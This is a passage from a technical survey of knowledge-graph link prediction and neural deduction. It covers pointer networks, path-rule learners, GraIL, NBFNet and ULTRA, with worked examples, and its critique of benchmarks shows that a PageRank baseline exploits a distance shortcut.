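Even the best models got only about a fifth of the full conversations completely right when the entities were new. An example from Raghu and colleagues shows why. The user asks for an overpriced Thai restaurant in Bangkok, the program suggests one, and the user asks for its address. The database contains several such restaurants, none of them in the training data. The correct answer was the address of restaurant 8, but all three copying models gave that of restaurant 4. The network without copying gave the address of a Spanish restaurant in London from its training data.

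This is the same problem as with Maria and Nikos. The copying models have learned to copy an address from the database into the answer, so they give the real address of a restaurant of the right kind. But they can't tell the new restaurants apart, so they can't match the one in the conversation with its own entry. Raghu and colleagues write that the models are forced to pick an address at random. GLMP also has trouble with similar entries. Wu and colleagues report that it can hardly cope if a driver has more than one doctor's appointment.

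A conventional program would easily find the address because it compares names exactly. Deduction likewise needs an encoder that recognises when two symbols are the same.

### Deduction by pointing

Ebrahimi, Eberhart and Hitzler (2021), in *On the Capabilities of Pointer Networks for Deep Deductive Reasoning*, applied pointer networks to deduction. Their network reads a graph as a sequence of symbols and outputs the positions of the symbols that make up the entailed facts. Hitzler (2021), in *Deep Deductive Reasoning*, a set of slides, gives a small example. With names filled in, the input could be

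City subClassOf Place , Capital subClassOf City

These are seven symbols, including the comma. The output is the positions 5, 2, 3, which stand for "Capital subClassOf Place". The answer has the same form for any names in those positions, so a network could in principle learn this pattern once and apply it to every graph.

A conclusion may contain a word that the input lacks. For example, (hasCapital, domain, Country) means that everything that has a capital is a country. Together with (France, hasCapital, Paris), it entails (France, type, Country), but neither input fact contains "type". A program can avoid this problem by adding the RDFS words to every input.

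The table gives the scores on RDF graphs, in percent, for the measure that Ebrahimi, Eberhart and Hitzler call exact match. They tried two kinds of input, one that treats each whole name as a symbol and one that splits names into subword units. They compared the pointer network with an LSTM that generates its output from a vocabulary, and with a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models.

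| System | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer network | whole names | 99 |
| Pointer network | subwords | 87 |
| Transformer | subwords, original names | 25 |
| Transformer | whole names, original | 4 |
| Transformer | renamed with arbitrary symbols | 5 |
| LSTM | | 0.17 |

The pointer network was also tested on EL+, a logic for statements such as "every capital is the seat of some government". Its score fell from 73 to 68 and then to 49 percent as the sets of statements got larger.

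Finally, they trained the network on graphs from one subject area and tested it on another without further training. Depending on the subject areas, it scored between 75 and 82 percent with subword input and between 47 and 96 percent with whole names. If correct, these results would contradict the 2019 claim that pointer networks are insufficient for transfer.

### How did the network represent a new name?

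The results with whole names are puzzling. A graph from another subject area contains many names that were not in the training data, and Ebrahimi, Eberhart and Hitzler do not explain how they encoded them. The pointer can output an unseen name by selecting its position in the input, but the encoder still needs a vector for that name.

Suppose all new names share one "unknown" vector. The input above then becomes

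unknown subClassOf unknown , unknown subClassOf unknown

The encoder would receive the same input if the facts were (City, subClassOf, Place) and (Drug, subClassOf, Chemical). The facts about cities and capitals entail a new fact about capitals, but these two entail nothing that links cities and drugs. The network therefore could not give the right answer in both cases.

If each new name had its own random vector, or if a program had first replaced the names with symbols from a shared pool, the network could recognise that "City" occurs twice. Singh and colleagues list renaming among their data preparation steps, which would fit this, but the range from 47 to 96 percent is wide for a network that ignores names. Subword input needs neither method because a new name usually consists of familiar pieces, which may be why its results varied less between subject areas.

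### The score counted names, not facts

Two of the three researchers, Eberhart and Hitzler, later concluded that the results do not hold up. In his 2021 slides, Hitzler had still rated the pointer network's performance as high and described it as able to transfer. *Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem* (Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) reports a new attempt with about 16,000 RDF graphs, in which fewer than 10 percent of the predicted triples had all three parts right.

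They then re-examined the earlier study and found two problems with its scores. The scores counted individual symbols, so a triple with two correct parts out of three still earned credit. The sequences were also filled out with blanks to make them the same length, and these blanks seem to have contributed heavily to the scores. When whole triples were scored instead, the good results disappeared.

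The blanks seem to have done more damage. If errors are independent, a network that gets 99 percent of symbols right gets 97 percent of triples right, and one that gets 87 percent of symbols right still gets 66 percent of triples right. To get only 10 percent of triples right, a network would have to get more than half of the symbols wrong. Blanks can hide an error of this size. If the true output has 60 symbols and the program fills it up to 600 with blanks, a network that outputs only blanks is right at 90 percent of the positions without producing a single fact. Blanks also distorted the memory network's accuracy figures.

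It is strange, however, that the blanks didn't help the LSTM, which scored 0.17 percent, or the Transformer, which scored at most 25 percent, more than they did. Perhaps the blanks affected the systems differently, or the comparison was unequal in some other way. In either case, the scores of 99 percent on one type of graph and up to 96 percent on new subject areas are not evidence that the network can deduce facts, and neither are the EL+ results. In their survey, Singh and colleagues accepted the improvement but noted that the dataset was small.

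Hitzler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. They suspect that the network tries to learn relationships between particular symbols instead of the rules. They also point out that pointer networks work for route planning, where the only relationship between cities is distance, while an RDFS reasoner has to handle many rules at once. Input order may be another problem, because an LSTM reads facts in sequence even though their order in a graph means nothing, and the network fails to connect two facts if several others stand between them. Vinyals and colleagues had similarly found in 2015 that an ordinary LSTM was less accurate on convex hulls when the important points came late in the input.

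Another possible reason is that the new attempt gave each distinct name its own entry in a lookup table, and Hitzler and colleagues don't mention renaming. Most names in such a collection probably occur in only a few graphs, so their vectors get little training. When the researchers split the names into pieces, the network often joined pieces of different names into names that don't exist. Neither study tested a pointer network that reads renamed graphs and is scored by whole triples, which would be a fairer test of the idea.

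For now, the evidence favours the pessimistic claim of 2019. Hitzler and colleagues know of no system that both writes out the facts a graph entails and transfers to graphs with new names. The memory network transfers but outputs only yes or no, and the systems that write out the facts work only with names from training.

### The weak Transformer

The Transformer's scores of 4 to 25 percent are weak evidence of what this type of network can do. It scored highest with subwords and the original names. Renaming reduced that score to 5 percent, although it had helped the memory network. Renamed symbols share no subwords, so the Transformer may have been relying on similarities in spelling that renaming removed.

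Later Transformers do much better at deduction. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies rules of the form "if A and B, then C" and uses several training measures to discourage shortcuts. As the networks got deeper, their direct answers became nearly as good as those of networks that write out each step first. Large language models also copy names from their input without a special copy mechanism, as GPT-4o did with random strings.

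### Link predictors already point

Copying adds very little to link prediction, because a link predictor already chooses its answer by pointing to an entity in the graph. TransE and DistMult score and rank every entity, so adding an entity to the graph adds a candidate answer. But the new entity's score is meaningless until it has a useful vector, which pointing does not provide.

Copying could help link predictors that write their answer as text. A language model can write a name that isn't in the graph, and a pointer over the candidates would prevent this. But the candidates have to be part of the input, which is impractical for a graph with millions of entities. Copying only from the facts about the new entity keeps the input short, but it often misses the answer. If the only fact about Maria is (Maria, bornIn, Athens), a model that copies from it to predict her nationality can output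 "Athens" but never "Greece". It would also need the fact (Athens, capitalOf, Greece) in its input, and some way to learn that people usually have the nationality of the country they were born in.

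## Can links be predicted with no entity vectors at all?

People usually have the nationality of their country of birth. This rule connects relations and doesn't mention any particular person or country, so a model can store it without storing anything about entities, and it should still hold in a graph where every entity is new.

### One rule, two graphs

In a path rule, a chain of relations between two entities implies a further relation between them. For example:

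(X, bornIn, Z) and (Z, capitalOf, Y) imply (X, hasNationality, Y)

AnyBURL, a rule learner from 2019, explores paths in the training graph and turns recurring patterns into rules of this form. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2023) explains that each rule has a confidence, which reflects how often its conclusion is true when its conditions hold. In the six-fact graph, the conditions hold for Claire, Paris and France, and for John, Athens and Greece. The graph records Claire's nationality but not John's, so the confidence is 1/2.

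Now take a second graph that shares no entities with the first:

- (Yuki, bornIn, Tokyo)
- (Tokyo, capitalOf, Japan)
- (Osaka, locatedIn, Japan)
- (Kenji, bornIn, Osaka)

For the query (Yuki, hasNationality, ?), the rule's conditions match if Z is Tokyo and Y is Japan. AnyBURL therefore predicts Japan with a confidence of 0.5, without a vector for Yuki or further training. The rule doesn't cover Kenji, because Osaka isn't a capital, but the same rule with locatedIn instead of capitalOf does. Only Claire meets the second rule's conditions in the six-fact graph, and she is French, so that rule has a confidence of 1, based on a single example.

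AnyBURL compares symbols exactly, so it avoids the chance matches that random vectors can cause in a neural theorem prover.

### Adding up paths

Neural LP, from 2017, and DRUM, a refinement from 2019, learn the importance of each path by gradient descent instead of counting examples. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, show that both fit one formula. Each relation has a weight at each step of a path, and

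score of Y = sum over all paths from X to Y of the product of the weights along the path

A program can compute this without listing the paths. It gives the query's entity the number 1 and every other entity 0. At each step, it passes the numbers along the links, multiplies them by the weights and adds up those that arrive at the same entity. If bornIn has a weight of 0.9 in the first step and capitalOf has 0.8 in the second, Tokyo gets 0.9 and Japan gets 0.72. An LSTM produces the weights.

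Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs using Path-based Neural Networks*, use LSTMs to process three paths between the two entities, each as a sequence of relation vectors. This represents a path in more detail than a product of single numbers does. If fewer than three paths connect the entities, another network processes three paths leading out of each entity. Neither network stores anything about the entities on the paths.

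### The subgraph between two entities

Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, proposed a model that reads all the short paths between two entities together. They called it GraIL. To score (Yuki, hasNationality, Japan), it works in three steps:

1. It collects the entities that are within a fixed number of links of both Yuki and Japan, and drops any that are not on a path between them. The rest form the enclosing subgraph, which here consists of Yuki, Tokyo and Japan.
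2. It labels each entity with its distance to Yuki and its distance to Japan. Tokyo gets (1, 1). Yuki always gets (0, 1) and Japan (1, 0), so the network can recognise the two ends of the query.
3. It starts message passing from these labels, with learned matrices for each relation and attention weights that depend on the relation in the query. A final layer computes the score from the average vector of the subgraph, the vectors of the two ends and a vector for the query relation.

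If the candidate is Osaka instead, Japan lies on the path, Tokyo's label is (1, 2), and Japan's is (2, 1). The labels replace the lookup table by giving the network a starting vector for every entity, but they describe only an entity's position relative to the query.

GraIL does much worse without its node labels. When Teru and colleagues replaced all the labels with (1, 1), the area under the precision-recall curve on the third Freebase pair fell from 91.7 to 82.1 percent. When they kept all entities near the two ends of the link, including those on no path between them, the area fell from 91.7 to 84.3 percent, and the network fitted its training data almost perfectly but did badly on the new graph.

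They also proved that GraIL can represent path rules. For any such rule, some setting of the parameters gives a non-zero score exactly when a chain in the graph satisfies the rule's conditions, even if every vector has only one entry. When several rules predict the same relation, the score can count how many apply. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds these parameters. De Jong and Sha showed how often a theorem prover fails to learn a rule it can express.

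GraIL's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. It extracts a new subgraph for every candidate, so a query over 10,000 entities needs 10,000 subgraphs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that GraIL would take about a month to rank all entities for the FB15k-237 test set on 40 processor cores and four GPUs.

### Marking the source

Zhu and colleagues' own model, NBFNet, took four minutes. It is based on the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating each node from its neighbours. NBFNet updates nodes in the same way to compute a vector for every candidate in one run.

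The query's entity, u, is the source. Only the source gets a starting vector, and this vector, q, stands for the relation in the query:

h_v(0) = q if v = u, and 0 otherwise

In each round t, every entity v then combines the messages that arrive along its links:

h_v(t) = AGG( all messages h_x(t−1) ∘ w_r(t) from facts (x, r, v), together with h_v(0) )

AGG can be a sum, an average or a maximum. Zhu and colleagues got their best results with a learned mixture of such operations. The message here multiplies position by position, as DistMult does, but a shift as in TransE or a rotation as in RotatE also works. The relation vector w_r(t) also depends on the query:

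w_r(t) = W_r q + b_r

The model learns a matrix W_r and a vector b_r for each relation in each round, so BornIn can have a large effect on a question about nationality and almost none on one about film awards. A small network turns each final vector h_v into the probability that v is the answer.

The program also adds a reversed copy of every fact, such as (Tokyo, bornIn⁻¹, Yuki), so that messages can travel in both directions along a link. During training it removes links that directly connect the two entities in the query, because the model would otherwise learn to rely on them instead of longer paths.

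### Two rounds by hand

Take the query (Yuki, hasNationality, ?) again, with vectors of length two and a plain sum as AGG. Suppose that q is (1, 1) and that training has produced these relation vectors:

- bornIn: (1, 0.5) in round 1 and (0.1, 1) in round 2
- capitalOf: (1, 0.2) in round 2

To keep the example short, let the reversed relations have zero vectors. In round 1, Yuki's vector travels along bornIn, and Tokyo receives (1, 1) ∘ (1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). In round 2, Tokyo's vector travels along capitalOf, and Japan receives (1, 0.5) ∘ (1, 0.2) = (1, 0.1). Tokyo itself gets a new message from Yuki, (1, 1) ∘ (0.1, 1) = (0.1, 1). If the score is the first number minus the second, the result is:

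| Entity | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuki | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Tokyo | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| Japan | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| Osaka | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Kenji | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Japan gets the highest score because it is at the end of the path "bornIn, then capitalOf". The same procedure is Neural LP if it uses single numbers instead of vectors and a sum as AGG.

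The relation vectors differ between rounds so that the order of relations matters. The sister of someone's father is their aunt, while the father of their sister is their own father. With the same vectors in each round, multiplication would give both paths the same result.

A message travels one link per round, so an answer three links away would still have a zero vector in this example. Zhu and colleagues found that the MRR on FB15k-237 rose from 0.345 with two rounds to 0.415 with six, and that going from six to eight added almost nothing. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a related weakness in *Towards Enhancing Relational Rules for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*. A candidate that messages first reach in the last round has information only from its shortest paths, although a longer path may contain better evidence. They add rounds that reach no new candidates, so that information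 from longer paths can arrive.

### Why new names change nothing

Suppose a program renames every entity in the graph, so that Yuki becomes e1, Tokyo e2 and Japan e3, with a different new name for each entity. NBFNet's scores stay exactly the same, which can be shown one round at a time:

1. At the start, an entity's vector depends only on whether it is the source. The entity e1 is the source of the renamed query exactly as Yuki was of the original, so it gets q, and all the others get zero.
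2. Suppose the vectors match after some round. The facts that point to e3 are the renamed versions of the facts that pointed to Japan, with the same relations and therefore the same relation vectors. The messages are identical, and AGG ignores their order, so e3 gets the vector Japan had.
3. The vectors therefore match after every round, and so do the scores.

The same argument applies to GraIL, because renaming entities doesn't change the distances between them, and to path rules, because their variables can stand for any entity. These methods have no vocabulary of entities, so they treat an entity added after training just like one that was in the training graph.

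The network of Ebrahimi and colleagues had to learn from many renamed graphs that the choice of symbol for an entity doesn't matter. NBFNet has this invariance by design. Random starting vectors, as in the ReFactor GNN, also remove the need for a trained vector for each entity, but the scores then vary with the random draw.

As with renaming, these models can't distinguish two people if the graph records the same facts about both. They also still need a trained vector for every relation, and they have no path to follow from an entity without any facts. The next section covers these last two problems.

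### Results on graphs of new entities

Teru and colleagues made twelve pairs of graphs to test GraIL, four each from WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995. In this entity-inductive setting, a model trains on one graph of a pair and predicts missing links in the other. Chen and colleagues and Khani and colleagues later used the same pairs for their models.

The table shows Hits@10 in percent, averaged over the four pairs from each source. RuleN, from 2018, is the same kind of rule learner as AnyBURL. Each correct answer is ranked against only 50 random candidates.

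| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 64.2 | 55.2 | 70.7 |
| DRUM | 64.2 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
| RuleN | 71.0 | 75.2 | 68.5 |
| GraIL | 73.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| NBFNet | 90.9 | 92.4 | not tested |

GraIL did better than all three rule learners on ten of the twelve pairs, and NBFNet did much better than GraIL on all eight pairs where Zhu and colleagues tested it. NBFNet also beat models with entity vectors when every entity had appeared in training. On the full FB15k-237, it had an MRR of 0.415, compared with 0.294 for TransE and 0.343 for DRUM, and it used about 3 million parameters to TransE's 30 million. Accurate link prediction therefore does not require a table of entity vectors, even where one is available.

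NBFNet's predictions can also be traced to paths. It predicted Japanese as the language of the film *Pearl Harbor* partly because one of the actors is Japanese and the official language of Japan is Japanese. For Oliver Hardy's nationality, the most important path went through an American performer who impersonated him. Such paths may be good evidence, but neither is a valid deduction.

Anil and colleagues suggest two reasons why rule learners fall behind even if their rules are good. First, AnyBURL gives a confidence of zero to every candidate that no rule predicts, so it leaves most entities unranked. Second, it ranks the others by their single most confident rule and uses further rules only to break ties. If two independent rules with confidences of 0.5 and 0.4 predict the same answer, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, but AnyBURL would use the 0.5 first. Rules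 are often not independent, though. "Lives in a country where people speak Z" and "works in a country where people speak Z" are almost the same evidence for speaking Z, and the calculation above would count that evidence twice.

Anil and colleagues put the five most confident matches for a candidate into a small graph and used a message-passing network to score them together. They used NBFNet to rank the candidates that no rule predicts. The combination performed nearly as well as NBFNet alone while using a small fraction of the evidence for the candidates that matter most.

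Anil and colleagues also tried a version in which NBFNet scored all the candidates, but candidates predicted by a rule always ranked above the rest. This version consistently beat NBFNet alone. They suspect that NBFNet tends to learn spurious correlations, which the rules filter out.

### A baseline that ignores relations

One spurious correlation turned out to be very simple. Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, ranked the candidates by Personalized PageRank, a method related to the one Google developed for ranking web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the source and follows random links, regardless of their relation or direction. At every step the walker returns to the source with probability α. The score of an entity v is the share of time the walker spends there:

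score(v) = α × sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (1 − α)^k × P(a random walk of k steps ends at v)

Nearby entities score higher because short walks have larger weights. With α = 0.15, a two-step walk has a weight of 0.85² ≈ 0.72, and a five-step walk has a weight of 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

In the small Japanese graph, the links form a chain from Yuki through Tokyo, Japan and Osaka to Kenji. With Yuki as the source, the PageRank scores are 0.33 for Tokyo, 0.20 for Japan, 0.13 for Osaka and 0.06 for Kenji. Japan therefore ranks second for Yuki's nationality. It would also rank second for Yuki's birthplace or employer, because PageRank doesn't use the relation in the query. PageRank also has no parameters to train.

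A method without entity vectors does badly on the full FB15k-237, as expected, but comes close to the best trained models on the entity-inductive datasets. The table shows Hits@10 in percent, this time with every entity in the graph as a candidate.

| Dataset | PageRank | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, full graph | 2.7 | 66.6 |
| FB15k-237, average of the four pairs | 42.7 | 66.2 |
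| WN18RR, full graph | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| WN18RR, average of the four pairs | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| ILPC, small | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| ILPC, large | 22.5 | 14.6 |

The ILPC datasets are the larger Wikidata graphs that Galkin and colleagues built in 2022. PageRank scores highest on the large one, but it was compared with weak models. The best trained model in the comparison was Galkin and colleagues' own baseline, NodePiece, which describes each entity by five of its relations and then uses message passing.

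On average, PageRank was 29 percent worse than the best trained model on the entity-inductive datasets and 25 percent worse on the datasets that also have new relations. Shomer and colleagues appear to divide the difference between the two scores by their average. Dividing by the trained model's score instead makes PageRank about 23 percent worse on the nine entity-inductive datasets where it loses. By either calculation, PageRank achieves most of the best trained model's score even though it ignores which relation is being predicted.

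Earlier results had suggested the same. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Relational Digraph* (2021) removed the relations from GraIL's messages, and three of its scores fell only from 0.627 to 0.620, from 0.279 to 0.255 and from 0.481 to 0.475, so the distance labels alone were evidently almost enough. In Teru and colleagues' figures, GraIL also did better on the new graph than on held-out links in its training graph for five of the twelve pairs, although they wrote that it did worse on new graphs. On the first WordNet pair, its Hits@10 was 82.5 percent on the new graph and 65.6 percent on the old one.

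### How cutting a graph creates the shortcut

PageRank works when correct answers are closer to the source than wrong ones. Shomer and colleagues measured this as a distance gap, the average number of links from the source to a wrong answer minus the average number to the correct one. Across 25 datasets, the correlation between this gap and PageRank's Hits@10 was 0.87.

The gap depends on how a dataset is made. Most of these datasets use the procedure of Teru and colleagues:

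1. Choose a few random entities from a large graph.
2. Collect everything within a few links of them, with a cap on the number of neighbours at each step. This is the training graph.
3. Remove the training graph from the large graph.
4. Repeat the first two steps on what is left to get the inference graph.

This removes many links, but it doesn't affect all pairs of entities equally. Athens and Greece are probably connected through dozens of people, universities and football clubs, so some short route between them is likely to survive. Athens and an unrelated film may be connected by only one or two short routes, and without those the shortest remaining route is long. Removing links therefore lengthens the shortest routes to wrong answers and leaves those to correct answers about the same length.

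The figures fit this explanation. The gap is only 0.46 links in the full FB15k-237, but it averages 2.42 in four datasets that other researchers cut from FB15k-237 with the same procedure. Correct answers are also better connected than wrong ones at the same distance. In the fourth Freebase pair, correct entities three links from the source had PageRank scores 328 percent higher than wrong entities at that distance.

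Part of PageRank's improvement must come from having fewer candidates to rank, since the full graph has 14,541 entities and the four inference graphs have between 1,093 and 3,051. But even in the smallest graph, a random ranking would put the correct answer in the top ten less than 1 percent of the time, so having fewer candidates can't by itself explain a Hits@10 of 42.7 percent.

Changing the procedure's settings didn't solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues made 51 new datasets from FB15k-237, varying the number of starting entities and the caps. PageRank's average Hits@10 ranged from 17 to 41 percent, compared with 2.7 percent on the full graph. The lowest value came from a dataset with only about 7,600 training triples, which is very little to learn from.

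### Datasets cut along natural boundaries

Shomer and colleagues therefore used standard clustering methods to divide each graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. They chose groups that resembled the full graph, trained models on one and tested them on the others. Removing such a group breaks few routes inside the remaining groups, so distances hardly change. On CoDEx-M, a graph based on Wikidata, the distance gap was 0.20 links in the full graph and 0.24 in the new inference graph.

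The table shows Hits@10 in percent on the new entity-inductive datasets, again with all entities as candidates. HetioNet is a biomedical graph, and RED-GNN, from *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Relational Digraph*, is a model similar to NBFNet.

| Inference graph | PageRank | NodePiece | Neural LP | RED-GNN | NBFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, first | 66.2 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| WN18RR, second | 24.0 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
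| CoDEx-M | 11.2 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| HetioNet, first | 3.2 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| HetioNet, second | 2.2 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 85.1 | 77.2 |

NBFNet and RED-GNN clearly learn more than distance. PageRank is nearly useless on CoDEx-M and HetioNet, but both models find many of the correct answers there in graphs where every entity is new. This is the best evidence that a model without entity vectors can transfer what it has learned about relations.

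Neural LP does much worse than the older tests suggested. Its average Hits@10 on WN18RR was 67.6 percent on the old datasets, only about five points behind NBFNet, but 26.4 percent on the new ones. It scores lower than even PageRank on both WordNet graphs. Its results on CoDEx-M and HetioNet vary greatly between training runs because it sometimes fails to learn anything.

The WordNet results are harder to interpret. NBFNet's average Hits@10 fell from 72.2 percent on the old datasets to 52.5 percent on the new ones, and Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut made the task harder. But PageRank fell by about as much, from 66.0 to 45.1 percent, so NBFNet's lead grew only from 6 points to 7. The new datasets still have the shortcut, because the full WN18RR has it too. Distance may be good evidence of a link in WordNet, where links mostly connect words with related meanings.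 A high score on any WordNet dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned rules.

The new datasets aren't harder in every case. The best score on the full HetioNet is 40.3 percent, about half of what RED-GNN and NBFNet get on the new inference graphs. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the full graph has 45,158 entities and the inference graphs have fewer than 2,500. That difference in size probably accounts for much of the difference in scores.

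### The old tests are still in use

Researchers still use the older datasets. *KGPFN* (2026) evaluates its model on 18 entity-inductive datasets, including all twelve pairs from Teru and colleagues and both ILPC datasets.

*Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of NBFNet, whose relation vectors depend on the relation in the query but not on the source entity. When predicting someone's profession, for example, facts about films are useful for James Cameron and facts about football for Leo Messi. The paper's model, Q-GNN, first computes a vector for the source from the facts around it, then uses this vector to adjust every message. This works for unseen entities because Q-GNN doesn't look up a stored vector for them, but it needs a type for each entity, such as "person" or "film", as input.

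The old pairs are a poor test of whether a change like this one helps. The first Freebase pair has only 205 test triples and the first WordNet pair only 188, so a difference of two or three points between models could be chance. Shomer and colleagues left out the NELL datasets because an earlier study had found most triples in NELL-995 too generic or meaningless to be useful. On all the WordNet and Freebase pairs, a model can gain accuracy by getting better at estimating distance. Researchers could easily check for this by reporting PageRank's score next to their own.

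PageRank has a legitimate use in link prediction. *Mixture of Length and Pruning Experts for Knowledge Graphs Reasoning* (2025) uses it to discard distant entities from very large graphs before running a trained model on the rest. This saves computation, and it works because most correct answers are near the source. PageRank is a problem only when a benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about relations but nearness alone is enough to score well.

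## Can one trained model serve a graph whose relations are new as well?

NBFNet has no table of entities, but it has a table of relations, so it works only for relations that were in its training graph. An NBFNet trained on facts about people has no rows for the relations in a graph about medicines, such as "inhibits" and "treats". Adding rows of random numbers for them produces random scores, as it did for Greece.

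NBFNet managed without an entity table by computing each entity's vector relative to the entity in the query. The same idea works for relations.

### Two graphs with nothing in common

Take six facts about two cancers, the proteins behind them and the drugs that act on those proteins:

- (BCR-ABL, drives, leukaemia)
- (BCR-ABL, linkedTo, leukaemia)
- (BRAF, drives, melanoma)
- (imatinib, inhibits, BCR-ABL)
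- (imatinib, treats, leukaemia)
- (vemurafenib, inhibits, BRAF)

The obvious missing fact is (vemurafenib, treats, melanoma). This graph shares no entities or relations with the six facts about Claire, John and their cities, so a model trained on those facts would face the entity-and-relation-inductive setting here. But the two graphs have the same shape. Imatinib corresponds to Claire, BCR-ABL to Paris and leukaemia to France. Vemurafenib corresponds to John, whose nationality is the missing fact in that graph. A model that can predict John's nationality could therefore predict what vemurafenib treats, if it could detect that "treats" has the same role in this graph as hasNationality has in the other.

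### A graph of relations

Galkin and colleagues built such a model in 2023 and called it ULTRA. It identifies a relation's role from the way its facts connect to those of other relations. For a query (h, q, ?), it works in three steps:

1. It builds a second graph, the relation graph, in which every node is a relation.
2. It runs message passing over the relation graph, starting from q. This gives every relation a vector relative to q.
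3. It runs a version of NBFNet over the original facts, using these vectors in place of trained ones.

The relation graph has four kinds of edge. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) states the condition for each. An edge from relation r₁ to relation r₂ is:

- **head-to-head** if some entity is the head of a fact with r₁ and the head of a fact with r₂
- **tail-to-tail** if some entity is the tail of both
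- **tail-to-head** if some entity is the tail of a fact with r₁ and the head of a fact with r₂
- **head-to-tail** if some entity is the head of a fact with r₁ and the tail of a fact with r₂

In the drug graph, imatinib is the head of facts with "inhibits" and "treats", so a head-to-head edge connects these two relations. Leukaemia is the tail of facts with "treats", "drives" and "linkedTo", so a tail-to-tail edge connects each pair of them. BCR-ABL is the tail of "inhibits" and the head of "drives", so a tail-to-head edge connects "inhibits" to "drives".

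In step 2, the query relation starts with a vector of ones and all the others start with zeros. In each round, every relation r combines its old vector with the messages that arrive along its edges:

new h_r = UPDATE( h_r, sum over edges (s, type, r) of h_s ∘ w_type )

The vector w_type is trained, but there are only four of them per round, one for each kind of edge.

Suppose the query relation is "treats" and training has produced (1, 0.5) for head-to-head edges and (1, 0.2) for tail-to-tail edges. To keep the example short, let UPDATE add the messages to the old vector, and leave out the edges that connect a relation to itself and the reversed relations that ULTRA also adds. After one round, the vectors are:

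| Relation | Counterpart in the graph about people | Edge to the query relation | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats | hasNationality | (is the query relation) | (1, 1) |
| inhibits | bornIn | head-to-head | (1, 0.5) |
| drives | capitalOf | tail-to-tail | (1, 0.2) |
| linkedTo | locatedIn | tail-to-tail | (1, 0.2) |

Step 3 now scores the candidate answers to (vemurafenib, treats, ?). Vemurafenib starts with the vector of "treats", (1, 1). In the first round, BRAF receives (1, 1) ∘ (1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). In the second round, melanoma receives (1, 0.5) ∘ (1, 0.2) = (1, 0.1). If the score is the first number minus the second, melanoma gets 0.9, BRAF gets 0.5 and everything else gets 0, so melanoma ranks first.

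For (John, hasNationality, ?), every number is unchanged, with Greece at 0.9 and Athens at 0.5. The model needs no information about countries or cancers. Its trained parameters give higher scores to paths whose first link starts at the same kind of entity as the query relation and whose last link ends at the same kind of entity as the query relation.

### What remains to be trained

ULTRA runs six rounds on each of the two graphs. It has about 177,000 parameters, of which 60,000 belong to the relation stage. None of them is specific to a particular entity or relation, so renaming every entity and relation would not change the scores.

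Ebrahimi and colleagues couldn't rename everything, because their network needed the RDFS words "type" and "subClassOf" to mean the same in every graph. ULTRA's only fixed vocabulary is the four kinds of edge. The drawback, as with renaming, is that the model has to work out in each new graph which relations go together.

One trained model can serve a graph with new relations only if those relations already have some facts in the graph. If there were no facts about "treats", such as (imatinib, treats, leukaemia), nothing would connect it to the other relations, and ULTRA couldn't distinguish it from any other relation that has no facts.

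The table also shows a loss of detail, since "drives" and "linkedTo" have the same vector. More rounds don't separate them, because they have the same edges to every other relation. "Drives" has two facts and "linkedTo" has one, but a single shared entity is enough to create an edge, and further shared entities don't change it. Two relations would have exactly the same edges less often in a graph of realistic size.

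### Results without further training

These models are called knowledge graph foundation models because researchers train them once and apply them to many graphs. Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-M together and tested it on 54 other graphs. For 40 of these, earlier papers had reported the MRR of a model trained on that graph. The table compares the best of those models with ULTRA, first zero-shot and then after brief further training on each graph (fine-tuning).

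| Test graphs | Best model trained on the graph | ULTRA, zero-shot | ULTRA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 inductive | 0.342 | 0.435 | 0.443 |
| 13 transductive | 0.348 | 0.312 | 0.379 |
| All 40 | 0.344 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

"Transductive" applies only to the other models here, since ULTRA was not trained on any of these graphs. On average, ULTRA beat the models trained for each graph, which is remarkable because it had no information about the graphs' entities or relations. Some of those models were weak, though. On the large ILPC graph, for example, ULTRA's Hits@10 was 42.4 percent, but the best model trained for that graph had done worse than PageRank.

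ULTRA did worse than the best trained models on all four WordNet pairs. Its average Hits@10 there was 67.9 percent, compared with 66.0 for PageRank, so its success on WordNet may come from little more than measuring how close entities are in the graph.

Its worst result was on ConceptNet100k, a sparse graph of everyday concepts, where its MRR was 0.082 against 0.320 for a model trained on that graph. It also did badly on AristoV4, which has 1,605 relations. Galkin and colleagues suspect that large, sparse or relation-rich graphs differ too much from the three it was trained on. Fine-tuning mostly closed the gap on both graphs.

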